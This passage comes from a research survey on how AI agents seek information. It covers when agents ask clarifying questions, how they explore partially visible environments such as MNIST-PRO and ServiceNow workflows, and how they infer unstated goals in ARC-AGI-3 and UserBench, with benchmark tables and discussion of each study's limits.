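- **Non-redundancy:** the share of questions that the issue had not already answered.
- **Diversity:** the share that did not resemble each other or questions about other issues.
- **Answerability:** the share with an answer in the full version of the issue.
- **Relevance:** the average importance of the information sought, using the weights from the earlier measurement.

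Questions that failed an early part earned no credit for the later parts. The reward again excluded task success, this time because measuring it would have required running the coding agent in full for every set of questions.

On 250 test issues, the coding agent solved 22.4% with no questions, 35.6% with questions from GPT-5, 36.8% with questions from CLARITI, and 41.6% with the full issue. CLARITI and GPT-5 effectively tied, since they differed by only three issues. But CLARITI asked an average of 3.0 questions per issue, 41% fewer than GPT-5's 5.1. Only about 37% of either model's questions had an answer in the full issue, so CLARITI got roughly one useful reply per issue and GPT-5 about two.

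When the researchers left answerability out of the reward, the coding agent's success rate fell to 24.4%, and they conclude that unanswerable questions do active harm. But something other than answerability must explain part of the drop. GPT-5 nano's questions were answerable about as often (33.9% compared with 34.1%), yet the agent solved 29.6% of the issues with them.

CLARITI's design also limits what it can find, because it asks all its questions before anyone has opened the code. Under a similar restriction in HiL-Bench, Opus 4.6 found only 11% of the database blockers.

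Developers can also improve the choice of questions without relying on the model's own judgement. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a method that looks for questions whose answers would change how the program behaves and discards the rest. This is close to the rule that information has value only if it could change a decision. With a limit of five questions per task, the method balanced precision and recall better than three alternatives did with each of the four coding agents tested. When the model was left to decide, it often missed necessary questions, while a method that asked whenever sample programs disagreed produced many unnecessary ones.

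### How often coding agents ask in real use

The finding that agents rarely ask unless told to does not seem to hold for at least one widely used product. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about 500,000 sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous.

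| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
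| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Vague requests account for only 13% of the stops, though stopping to offer a choice between approaches can also resolve an ambiguity. People's most common reason for interrupting suggests that they still had to supply facts the agent had not asked for. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and that product features, such as a mode for planning before acting, may affect how often it asks. Claude also classified the data, which cover one company's product in late 2025 and early 2026.

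An agent's questions can also have little to do with missing information. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) analyses the log of a project in which a person and a coding agent sped up programs for graphics processors. The agent asked 35 structured questions, and 24 of them included an option to accept the current result or stop. Every large improvement followed a question from the person that either rejected a limit the agent had claimed or directed the agent to a different part of the system, and none followed a message that supplied a missing fact. This is one project, but it shows why counting questions is a poor way to measure how well an agent gathers information.

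Many users also prefer to correct an agent after it has acted. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of recorded sessions with coding agents, found that the most common type of user has a stable goal and corrects the agent's output in detail. Another type makes vague requests and leaves the decisions to the agent. For the first type, a wrong guess may be only a small inconvenience if the agent's work is easy to undo.

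### Do simulated users answer too readily?

Tests with simulated users probably overstate how well agents would recover from vague requests made by real people. A simulated user replies at once, has the full answer and will take any number of questions, while a real person may be away, may not know the answer or may not have decided what they want. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated user in Ambig-SWE may be more cooperative than real ones. It even had information about which files to change, which somebody reporting a bug often would not have.

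The bias can also run the other way. A colleague who hears a clumsy question can often work out what is behind it, or mention something else the agent ought to know. When the tool in HiL-Bench doesn't recognise a question as relevant, it returns only "irrelevant question". In a comparison with human judgements, it recognised 91% of the relevant questions and rejected the rest, about one in eleven. The researchers then added more phrasings for tasks where it did badly. Even a few such rejections can matter when a task needs four answers.

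Results also depend on the kind of user the language model imitates. In PersonaCUABench, agents completed 50.4% of the requirements when the simulated users were experts and 40.2% when they were older adults, on the same underlying tasks. This gap of about 10 percentage points is smaller than the gap between the best and worst agent models, which was 14 points with experts and 16 with older adults. One language model played all of these users, so the figures are better evidence that the type of user affects results than of how real older adults would fare.

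Clarifying questions can also change how people behave afterwards, which a simulated user is unlikely to show. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), 180 participants judged a language model's responses, some of which contained a deliberate error. Participants agreed with the faulty paragraph 66% of the time when the model had asked clarifying questions first, compared with 57% when it had not. They also reported the error less often (30% compared with 38%), probably because being asked made them more confident that the model had understood them. If so, the benefit of asking has to be weighed against people checking the response less carefully, as well as the time they spend answering.

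### When an agent should investigate instead

A low rate of asking is not always a fault, because a capable agent should often look for the answer itself. The sales-report agent, for example, could check last quarter's report before asking the manager. In Ambig-SWE, the Claude Sonnet models read the code first and asked only about what they could not find there. Sonnet 4 obtained file locations from the user in 12% of issues, while Llama and DeepSeek did so in about 30%. A benchmark that simply rewarded more questions would have penalised the Claude models for reading the code first.

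But even Sonnet 4 solved significantly more issues when it could ask questions. With only the short issue and nobody to ask, it explored the code and tried so many solutions that the researchers ran this setting on 100 issues instead of 500 to limit the expense.

In HiL-Bench, the agent can get the missing information only by asking, so continuing to search for it is a mistake. Claude Opus 4.6 used up to five times as many tokens as other models, many of them on exploration. Because searching never finds the answer, the benchmark can show that an agent failed to ask when it had to, but not whether the agent can distinguish those cases from ones where more reading would have been enough.

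The choice between asking and continuing may also become less stark. According to OpenAI, Astra can send a question while it continues with work that does not depend on the reply. If no reply comes, it proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits before consequential decisions. An agent that works this way loses less time by asking, although each question still takes up the attention of the person who answers it.

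## How well do agents explore an environment they cannot fully see?

Suppose the manager who asked for the Q3 numbers is on a long flight, and the agent has to find the information on its own. It must choose where to look next, keep track of what it has seen, correct itself when a new fact contradicts an old one, and decide when it knows enough to write the report. Researchers study these steps in small artificial worlds, where they can record every move and work out which step went wrong.

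### Choosing what to try

A classic test of exploration is the multi-armed bandit. The agent has a limited number of presses to divide among several buttons, each of which gives a reward with a fixed probability that the agent doesn't know. Pressing the button with the best record so far seems most likely to bring an immediate reward, but pressing a neglected one may reveal that it is better. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on this problem in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*. In the main version, one of five buttons gave a reward 60% of the time and the other four did so 40% of the time.

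An agent that always presses the button with the highest average reward so far (the greedy rule) can permanently abandon the best button. Suppose it starts by trying each button once. The best button gives no reward on that first press 40% of the time, and at least one of the other four gives a reward 87% of the time (1 − 0.6⁴). When both happen, the best button's average is zero, while the average of any button that has given a reward stays above zero, so the agent never presses the best button again. This sequence alone occurs in 35% of runs. In simulations of 100 presses, agents using the greedy rule never pressed the best button during the second half in 48% of runs. With two standard algorithms that give less-tried buttons another chance, this happened in only 1% and 2% of runs.

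GPT-4 with the simplest prompt behaved much like the greedy rule. In five of ten runs, it never pressed the best button during the second half, and in a longer test of 500 presses, it stopped pressing that button early in more than 60% of runs. A short test that scored only rewards would have missed this failure. Over 100 presses, GPT-4's median reward was higher than that of either standard algorithm, because in some runs it found the best button early and kept pressing it.

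Only one combination of model and prompt explored well. GPT-4 did so when the prompt hinted that it should explore, told it to reason step by step, and gave its history as a count and an average for each button instead of a raw list. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that the summary was important, and warn that nobody may be able to write one in advance for a more complex environment. However, their direct comparison is limited evidence because it had only 40 runs of each kind. GPT-4 abandoned the best button in about one run (3%) with the summary and five (12%) with the raw list.

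These models are long out of date. Some later systems avoid the problem by leaving exploration to a conventional algorithm. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) describes systems in which a bandit algorithm chooses the reasoning strategy, or which language model to use at each step.

Every action in a bandit problem has a chance of earning a reward, but in many environments the most useful action, such as comparing two totals before writing a report, earns none. *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability* (Fang and Ke, 2025) tested whether agents take such actions when the environment doesn't work as they expect. In one of its simulations, a miscalibrated robot arm always lands a fixed distance from where the agent sends it. In others, a robot's controls are reversed or tubes of paint have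 the wrong labels.

Their method, InfoSeeker, makes the model propose tests before each plan, such as sending the arm to a few points and noting where it ends up. The agent carries out the tests, and the model summarises the results and then plans the task. Fang and Ke compared this with four other methods, which learn only from what happens when they carry out a plan. The table gives the share of tasks that agents completed within 100 actions, and "best rival" is whichever of the four did best on that task.

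| Hidden problem | Gemini 2.0 Flash: best rival | Gemini 2.0 Flash: InfoSeeker | GPT-4o: best rival | GPT-4o: InfoSeeker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm lands off target | 6% | 80% | 12% | 22% |
| Robot's controls are reversed | 18% | 46% | 8% | 44% |
| Paint container is already dirty | 60% | 80% | 76% | 78% |
| Paint tubes have wrong labels | 6% | 14% | 10% | 36% |
| One stack of blocks, contents of store unknown | 22% | 62% | 20% | 34% |
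| Several stacks of blocks, contents of store unknown | 36% | 34% | 50% | 26% |

The gain of 74 percentage points in the paper's abstract is the robot-arm result with Gemini. Averaged over all six tasks, the gain over the best rival was 28 points with Gemini and 11 with GPT-4o. On an established travel-planning benchmark, InfoSeeker passed 6.1% of tasks and the best rival 5.6%.

Fang and Ke also tested whether a warning worked as well as a procedure. They gave the rival methods the same description of what might be uncertain. On the single-stack task, the best of them rose from 22% to 28%, still far below InfoSeeker's 62%. Both models could plan a test and use its result when the procedure required one, but a warning that something might be wrong rarely led them to run one.

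### Putting the pieces together

An agent that looks in the right places still has to combine what it sees. *MNIST-PRO* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) tests this with handwritten digits, which the tested models can usually read easily. A grey mask covers each picture except for a square window that shows about 8% of it. The agent moves the window up, down, left or right, and names the digit when it is ready. In a harder version, two digits stand side by side and the agent must name both in order. The agent has up to 36 steps for one digit and 78 for two, which is enough to see the whole picture, and using more steps does not lower its score.

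The researchers ran ten models on 100 pictures of each kind. When the models could see the whole picture, their average accuracy over both versions ranged from 72.5% to 98%. When they saw it only through the window, with every earlier glimpse still in the conversation, the range was 6.5% to 61%. Gemini 3.7 Flash did best through the window, with 75% on single digits and 47% on pairs. Claude Opus 5 fell from 93% to 49% on single digits and from 91% to 17% on pairs. Five of the ten models named no pairs correctly through the window.

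Toh and colleagues then tested four forms of memory for the agent: images of all its past glimpses, only its own written notes, notes with coordinates added to make a map, and a single growing picture into which software pasted each new glimpse. No form was best for every model. Gemini 3.7 Flash named 22% of pairs with the images, 6% with the notes, 28% with the map and 38% with the growing picture. GPT-5.6 Sol never named more than 1% at its default setting.

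Their most useful experiment separates how well agents choose where to look from how well they combine what they see. They took runs in which agents had relied on written notes. After the agent had finished looking, they pasted its glimpses into one picture and asked the same model to read it. The agent had seen nothing new, so any improvement must come from having the glimpses in one picture. The table shows the results for pairs of digits.

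| Model | Whole picture in view | Written notes | Same glimpses pasted together | Share of pen strokes seen | Moves that returned to an earlier position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 89% | 18% | 69% | 82% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91% | 13% | 67% | 81% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97% | 6% | 51% | 61% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96% | 15% | 49% | 65% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 20% | 35% | 56% | 14% |
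| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82% | 0% | 6% | 43% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62% | 0% | 4% | 44% | 72% |

The models failed for different reasons. Claude Opus 5 lost 78 percentage points when it had to work from notes, and pasting the glimpses together recovered 54 of them, so it had mostly looked in the right places but failed to combine what it found. GPT-5.6 Terra lost 62 points and recovered only 4. It had seen less than half of the pen strokes and spent most of its moves revisiting places, so no form of memory could have helped it much. It also read only 62% of pairs correctly when nothing was hidden, which points to weak perception as well. This separation of causes is not exact, because a picture with grey patches may be hard to read for reasons unrelated to exploration.

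Forgetting is only part of the difficulty. Agents with written notes could not look back at earlier images, but pasting the glimpses together also helped agents that could. Claude Opus 5 named 13% of pairs when it had every glimpse available as a separate image, and 36% when the researchers pasted the same glimpses together.

Arghal and colleagues saw a further problem in the foggy grids they tried before settling on fully visible ones. Fog hid any cell that was more than three cells away or behind a wall, but once the agent had seen a cell, it stayed visible on the map. The agent also received its past moves and the full conversation. Because the software stored and combined the agent's observations, the agent only had to read the map.

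OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B still retraced its steps needlessly, ran into walls and headed for dead ends that the map already showed. Neither more reasoning effort nor showing the model its earlier reasoning helped. The stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking avoided the walls but made the other mistakes. Both models reasoned almost entirely about the next step from the current cell and rarely about where they had been, which Arghal and colleagues call "tunnel vision". They give no scores for these early trials, so it is unclear how often the failure occurs.

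### Stopping too soon and keeping a first guess

An agent also has to decide when to stop looking. Toh and colleagues audited 1,600 runs in which the picture contained two digits and found 323 in which the agent named only one. In 238 of those, the agent had seen no part of the other digit. Typically it found one digit, reached a nearly blank area and took it for the end of the picture. These runs used about 15 of the 78 available steps, although another look would not have lowered the score and might have changed the answer.

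If naming a pair were no harder than naming one digit twice, the success rate for pairs would be the square of the rate for single digits. For Gemini 3.7 Flash in the ordinary conversation, the expected rate is 56%, not far above the actual 47%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the expected rate is 14%, but the actual rate was zero. Sol answered after an average of 14 steps, too few to examine both digits properly. In the version that kept past glimpses as images, raising the reasoning setting increased Sol's average from 17 steps to 35 and its score on pairs from 1% to 29%.

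Looking for longer does not always help. Claude Sonnet 5 took an average of 43 steps on pairs of digits and named none correctly. Across models, agents named 1% of pairs when they had seen a quarter or less of one digit, and only 26% even when they had seen more than three quarters of both.

Some of the remaining errors came from early guesses that the agent never corrected. In 17 of 39 failed runs, Gemini 3.7 Flash wrongly identified a digit along the way, and in 15 of those it kept the wrong digit in its final answer. Written notes may encourage this, because an agent that writes down that the left digit is a 3 may leave out how sure it was. Under Bayes' rule, a possibility that starts with a probability of 1 stays at 1 unless the agent sees something that would be impossible if it were true, so a guess recorded as a fact is very hard to correct.

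Seeing a picture that grew at every step seems to have made some agents stop exploring earlier. With this picture, GPT-5.6 Terra answered after about 7 steps on single digits and was right 31% of the time. When it explored with written notes and the researchers pasted the glimpses together only at the end, it took 24 steps and was right 56% of the time. Toh and colleagues suggest that repeatedly seeing an incomplete picture may confuse the agent. The picture may also look complete enough to answer from. In METR's 2025 transcripts of ordinary computer work, o1 similarly often submitted an answer before reading all the relevant code.

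### When the tool reports success

Office software often doesn't show where information is missing, as the grey mask in MNIST-PRO does. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on ServiceNow, a commercial platform for managing equipment, support requests and staff records. The test version contains more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows, which are small programs that respond to a change in one record by changing others. In one example, one action on a support ticket produced 88 logged changes across four database tables.

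Suppose an agent has to assign two pieces of equipment to an employee, and nobody may hold equipment above their security clearance. Both items match the employee's clearance, so both assignments look permissible. But the first assignment gives the employee more than three items, which triggers a hidden workflow that lowers their clearance by one level. A second workflow then takes away equipment that now exceeds their clearance, while the agent has received only success messages.

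Gupta and colleagues tested four models on 50 tasks of this kind, which took an average of 13 steps. In one condition the agent received only the tools' ordinary replies. In the other it also received a log of every change in the database, including changes made by hidden workflows.

| Model | Completed, ordinary replies | Completed without breaking a rule, ordinary replies | Completed, with change log | Completed without breaking a rule, with change log |
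|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% | 32% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 6% | 42% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 4% | 58% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% | 36% | 14% |

With ordinary replies, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 16 of the 50 tasks but broke a rule in 14 of them. The agent could not see most of the harm. With the log, it completed 29 tasks, 15 of them without breaking a rule.

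So missing observations caused only part of the failure, since some of it remained when the agent could see every change. The log lists changes only after an action and doesn't include the rules behind them. By the time a drop in an employee's clearance appears in the log, the violation may already have happened, so the agent has to predict the effect before acting. In separate tests, the models scored below 30% both at predicting the changes an action would cause and at identifying the action behind a set of changes.

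Experts made the tasks deliberately difficult by studying the hidden workflows and designing sequences of actions that would trigger violations, so the scores do not measure how often an agent would break rules in ordinary office work. The agents also had no chance to learn how the system behaved before the test began. A new employee with the same instructions might also assign the second laptop, and would learn about the clearance rule from the resulting complaint.

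### What a better harness recovers

Some of these weaknesses depend on the harness as well as the model. Toh and colleagues repeated MNIST-PRO with a harness that let agents write files and run code. Without being told to, Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote programs that pasted its glimpses together. Its score rose from 75% to 88% on single digits and from 47% to 63% on pairs. It also looked for longer, taking 41 steps on pairs instead of 28. In a small test, Claude Opus 5 was right in 21 of 26 runs with such a harness and 12 of 26 without it.

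The same tools barely helped GPT-5.6 Terra, which scored 31% on single digits with them and 30% without. When it could carry notes from one picture to the next, it worked out a way to paste glimpses together and stored the method, but used it in only about 2% of later runs. Gemini did reuse its stored method, but its accuracy did not improve, perhaps because it had already been pasting glimpses together without notes. By then, Gemini's problem was reading the assembled image. In 92 of 100 runs with pairs of digits, it saw at least three quarters of both digits, yet it got 32 of those runs wrong. Its programs often redrew the digits as text characters or at low resolution, which may have made them harder to recognise.

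An agent cannot discover a rule by combining partial observations if none of them contains it. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that tries to discover such rules by experiment. A program checks every action against the company's stated policies before it runs, and a ledger stores what the agent has learned about the records. After a set of practice tasks, another agent searches the history for surprises, such as a value that changed although nobody had set it. It proposes an earlier action as the cause, tests the idea in a fresh copy of the environment, and adds the rule to the ledger only if it passes.

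In one of these tests, the first explanation was that the recorded cost of equipment increased automatically above $10,000. The agent then tried lower amounts, found that these costs changed as well, and replaced the threshold with the correct rule, that the increase applied when someone created the record. Across all four models, the harness ran 64 such checks. It accepted 50 ideas unchanged and 8 after revision, and left 6 unresolved. The researchers compared the 54 facts in the final ledgers with the real workflows and found 49 fully correct and 5 partly correct.

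The table shows how often agents completed World of Workflows tasks without breaking a rule. ReAct is a loop of reasoning and acting, with no ledger or policy check.

| Model | ReAct | Harness before practice | Harness after learning hidden rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 35% | 35% | 65% |
| Kimi K3 | 20% | 25% | 70% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 35% | 30% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 25% | 50% | 80% |

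Before the practice tasks, policy checks and record-keeping clearly helped only DeepSeek. Checking someone's clearance is of little use if the agent doesn't know that the clearance has just changed. Deleting only the learned rules from GLM's finished harness lowered its score from 75% to 40%. An alternative method that learned only from changes visible in the tools' replies scored 45% to 60%.

These results come from 20 test tasks, so each task accounts for five percentage points. The practice and test tasks were variants of the same ten types, so a rule the agent learned in practice was likely to be relevant in the test. The ReAct scores are much higher than the 2% to 8% that Gupta and colleagues reported, but the difference is weak evidence of progress because the models differ and the test uses only 20 of the original 50 tasks.

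The largest reservation is that the harness experimented on a fresh copy of the system, where it could create records, move equipment and watch what happened without affecting anyone. Each check took between 13 and 19 actions on average. The harness also learned from the benchmark's scoring of the practice tasks. In a live company, every experiment would change a real record, and nobody would grade the results. Agents can evidently discover hidden rules when they have a safe place to experiment, but it is unclear whether they could do so while working in the real system, which would be harder.

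### Do small worlds predict large ones?

Small environments make it possible to identify why an agent fails. When an agent misreads a digit after seeing all of it, the cause cannot be a workflow or a badly documented tool. The same mistake also occurs in environments of very different sizes. The agents that kept sending a miscalibrated arm to the wrong place and the agents that assigned one laptop too many both acted on untested assumptions about their environment.

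However, these scores may not carry over to other tasks. Arghal and colleagues suspect that models did badly in partly hidden mazes because their training on mathematics and code does not transfer to them. If so, the same models may explore a code repository far better than a grid, because a repository is much closer to that training. MNIST-PRO without tools also prevents models from writing programs, which most working agents can do. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 16 points higher on pairs when it could write a program.

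Small worlds can also be too easy. An agent in MNIST-PRO knows what its moves do and that the answer is made of digits, and it can see where the mask is. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small unfamiliar games, gives agents less help because it does not state the rules or the goal. In World of Workflows, the agent may not know there is anything to look for. Greater persistence would help GPT-5.6 Sol find the second digit, but it would not help an agent that has received a success message and sees no reason to check further.

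Testing the same models on both picture exploration and office tasks would be the direct way to see whether the two abilities are connected, but MNIST-PRO and the harness study share only one model, GPT-5.6 Terra. It was among the weakest at finding digits, yet without a harness it tied for first among the four models on office tasks. One case cannot establish a pattern, and the two studies compared it with different models, but the result is a reason for caution about ranking agents for office work by how well they explore a picture.

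The consequences of a wrong move also differ. In MNIST-PRO or a foggy grid, an agent that looks in the wrong place wastes a step. In a live database, an action taken only to see what happens may remove someone's access or change a cost, and the agent may not be able to undo it. The agent therefore has to judge whether an experiment is safe before knowing its effects, which the digit and grid tests never require.

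## Can agents work out a goal that nobody has stated?

Agents that searched for hidden digits or workflow rules knew what they were trying to achieve. Sometimes an agent has to work out the goal too, and how it can do so depends on where the goal is. In a video game without instructions, the goal is part of the environment, and a player can infer it by trying things and noticing what ends the level. A goal can also be in a user's head. The manager knows which version of "the numbers" she wants, so the agent has to learn it from her. In other cases the goal is an unwritten standard of quality, such as what makes a research paper convincing. Experts can often tell whether a paper meets that standard but may not be able to state it fully, even when an agent asks.

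An agent in any of these situations has some way to learn about the goal, but AM-Bench deletes the goal from a complete task and leaves the agent's questions unanswered.

### Inferring the goal of a game

The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces a set of small puzzle games, also called ARC-AGI-3, that come without instructions. The player sees which level it has reached and a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Each action produces a new picture or a short animation, and nothing changes while the player is thinking.

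The player is not told what the objects are, what the keys do or what completes a level. The original prompt for AI models said "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and otherwise only explained how to reply, so models were told to win but not what counts as winning. In assistance-game terms, the reward function and the transition function are both hidden.

The designers tried to make prior knowledge useless. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, and the designers assumed only basic ideas, such as that objects persist, shapes can be symmetrical and some objects pursue goals. The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned. Random play wins the first level of one public game, ls20, once in 355 attempts, which is more often than the limit of one in 10,000 that the designers set for levels in general.

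In FT09, another public game, the player has to infer the meaning of small patterned tiles that appear among other tiles. According to *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), the patterned tiles specify which of their neighbours must match a reference colour and which must differ from it.

To work out the goal, a player might try an input, compare the pictures before and after, and find that a tile has changed colour. It might guess that all the tiles should be the same colour, make them so, and drop the idea when the level doesn't end. It might then notice that the patterned tiles never change, treat them as clues, and try a few readings of the patterns until one arrangement ends the level. The next level has a different layout, so the player can check whether its rule still works or the first success was luck.

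People's reasoning in these games is not well documented. The official human data are replays, which record players' moves but not the reasons for them. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) adds recordings of players thinking aloud.

### How the score counts actions

The ARC Prize Foundation tested each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two completed every level on their first attempt. It bases its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games on this test, which does not show that most people finish most games.

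For each level that an agent completes, the score is:

S = (h / a)²

Here a is the number of actions the agent took, and h is the human baseline, roughly the median number of actions among people who completed that level. An agent that beats the baseline can score slightly more than 100% on a level. Only actions in the game count, so longer reasoning doesn't lower a model's score.

Exploration lowers an agent's score. If the human baseline is 20 actions and an agent spends 20 learning the rules and then 20 playing perfectly, it scores (20/40)² = 25%. The baseline also includes some exploration, because the people were seeing the game for the first time. However, it leaves out everyone who failed the level, much as METR's task lengths leave out failed attempts.

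Later levels count for more. In the paper's example of a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5. An agent that completes the first three levels as efficiently as the baseline scores 6/15, or 40%. An agent that completes all five has found out how to win every level, but it scores 25% if it takes twice as many actions as the baseline, so a score is not the share of games an agent has solved.

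### From 0.5% to 62.7%

All the scores in this table come from the 55 semi-private games, which ARC Prize keeps unpublished and uses to test companies' models.

| Model | Date (2026) | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March release, as scored in April | 0.50% | Original prompt |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | Standard harness |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 30.16% | Standard harness, high reasoning effort |
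| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 62.7% | Standard harness, maximum reasoning effort |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 99.9% | Provider Adapter harness, high reasoning effort |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of the four models tested at the release, an average of 0.50% across 55 games. Completing only the first level of a five-level game at human efficiency is worth 6.7%, so this average is equivalent to doing that in about four of the games and completing nothing in the rest. Successful human attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes, so the models' failure in March had little to do with the length of the tasks.

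The result for Opus 5 comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), which also reports that the model completed five public games no model had beaten before. ARC Prize only had time to test the model at high effort.

The early scores are not strictly comparable with the later ones because ARC Prize rewrote the prompt to explicitly invite models to carry notes forward. It announced the change when Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%, and said it would not retest the six earlier models (ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*). The new wording probably explains little of the rise, since GPT-5.6 Sol still scored only 7.8% in July.

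Several models have since scored above 97%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% on 13 October, Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% on 9 November, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% on 10 November, and GPT-6.2 at 100% on 17 November. ARC Prize's leaderboard combines results from both harnesses, so these scores are not directly comparable with the series that ends at 62.7%.

### What the second harness changes

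Astra's two scores are for the same model and date from the same day. The difference between them comes from what Astra could remember from one action to the next.

On the Standard harness, a model keeps the notes it writes in its replies but loses its private reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that the harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record of a game exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model lost the record of its early moves as well as the reasoning behind them. OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games with its reasoning retained and old messages summarised instead of deleted. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

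According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its uniform setup, with no company-specific settings, keeps the comparison between models fair. In September, ARC Prize also began publishing results from the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves a model's reasoning and summarises long conversations in the way OpenAI had recommended.

In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra's score on the Standard harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% across reasoning effort settings. On the Provider Adapter, it stayed between 96.7% and 99.9%, even with reasoning effort set to "none". Astra's lower scores on the Standard harness therefore seem to come mostly from losing its memory of what it had worked out, rather than from being unable to work it out. Extra reasoning partly made up for this, perhaps because the model had to reconstruct the game at each step.

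ARC Prize had good reasons to distrust harnesses in general. In a variant of one public game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had developed using three public games. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The harness contained strategies that people had worked out, and these helped only in games they suited. This objection is weaker against the Provider Adapter, because keeping the model's reasoning and summarising old messages are not strategies for particular games, and OpenAI uses both features in its own products.

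Astra's Standard score of 62.7% is still the one to compare with earlier results, such as Sol's 7.8%, which also came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including TNW's own, had compared Sol's score with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness.

### What the games show about discovering goals

Results since March are strong evidence that language models can discover goals for themselves, although it was reasonable to argue in March that they could not. Astra succeeded at private games it had not seen before, without being told how to win them and without trying everything. On the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people even after they could solve the games, but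 now says this is true only of brute-force methods.

Records of Astra's play also suggest that it builds a model of each game. In the public game s5i5, it used its own shorthand to record the lengths of the moving parts and the order in which to change them. In tu93, a maze with guards and patrols, it ran in another harness that let it write code. It first wrote a pathfinding program, then added rules for combat and later for the patrols' movements, and wrote a script to compare its predictions with what happened.

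How agents compare with people depends on which people are counted. OpenAI estimates from the published records that the average human tester scored 48% when testers who gave up are included. The estimate appears to cover the public games, which are easier than the private ones, and OpenAI has an interest in the result. Still, the estimate suggests that even Astra's Standard score may be above that of a typical tester.

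Some critics suspect that companies have trained their models for this kind of game. The Decoder noted in July that Anthropic had not explained the jump by Opus 5, that targeted data and reinforcement learning were plausible causes, and that independent tests suggested narrower gains. ARC Prize believes that something similar happened with its two earlier benchmarks. In one of those tests, Gemini 3 used the benchmark's number code for colours, which the prompt had not mentioned. A model trained on thousands of invented games may learn how puzzle designers usually hide a goal, which would help less in an office. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a different criticism, that Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimisation. That doesn't fit the 62.7% well, because Astra achieved it through the same minimal interface that ARC Prize offers every model.

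The ability is also far from universal. A model can be good at inferring a rule from evidence it is given but bad at producing the evidence itself by acting. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, two benchmarks in which a model infers a rule from a few worked examples. In November it scored 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, in which a model has to act to get the evidence.

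The design of the games matters more for how far the result extends. Each game has a solution built in by its designer, and at least two people out of ten found it in under half an hour. The player knows that a goal exists, and the end of a level confirms that it has found the right one. An agent that sends the manager the wrong figures gets no such signal, and she may not notice the mistake for weeks. ARC Prize describes the games as deterministic and closed-ended, and says they do not represent the complexity of the real world. The guards in tu93 can stop a player, but nothing in these games deceives the player or hides evidence in response to what the player is looking for.

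### Drawing preferences out of a user

An agent can check its guess about a goal with the user, but only if it asks the right question and understands the answer. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests this with travel planning. A simulated user asks for help with a trip but mentions only basic facts, such as the dates and the need for a hotel. The user also has preferences about flights, hotels, apartments, rental cars or restaurants, but never states them directly. For example, a user who wants a direct flight might say that her schedule is tight and she likes routes with little time in transit.

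The user reveals a preference when the agent asks about something relevant, or after several turns without progress. Even a good question gets only a hint, whereas HiL-Bench's ask_human tool returned the exact missing fact when the agent asked about it. The agent can also search a database for each part of the trip. Each search returns up to about 18 options. A few of these satisfy every preference for that part, and one of those few is the best value. The agent then recommends one option for each part.

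The researchers tested 11 models on 471 scenarios, with a limit of 20 turns. The table shows six of them.

| Model | Recommended an option that met every preference | Preferences learned by asking | Preferences the user volunteered | Questions that drew out a preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.1% | 24.1% | 3.3% | 27.8% |
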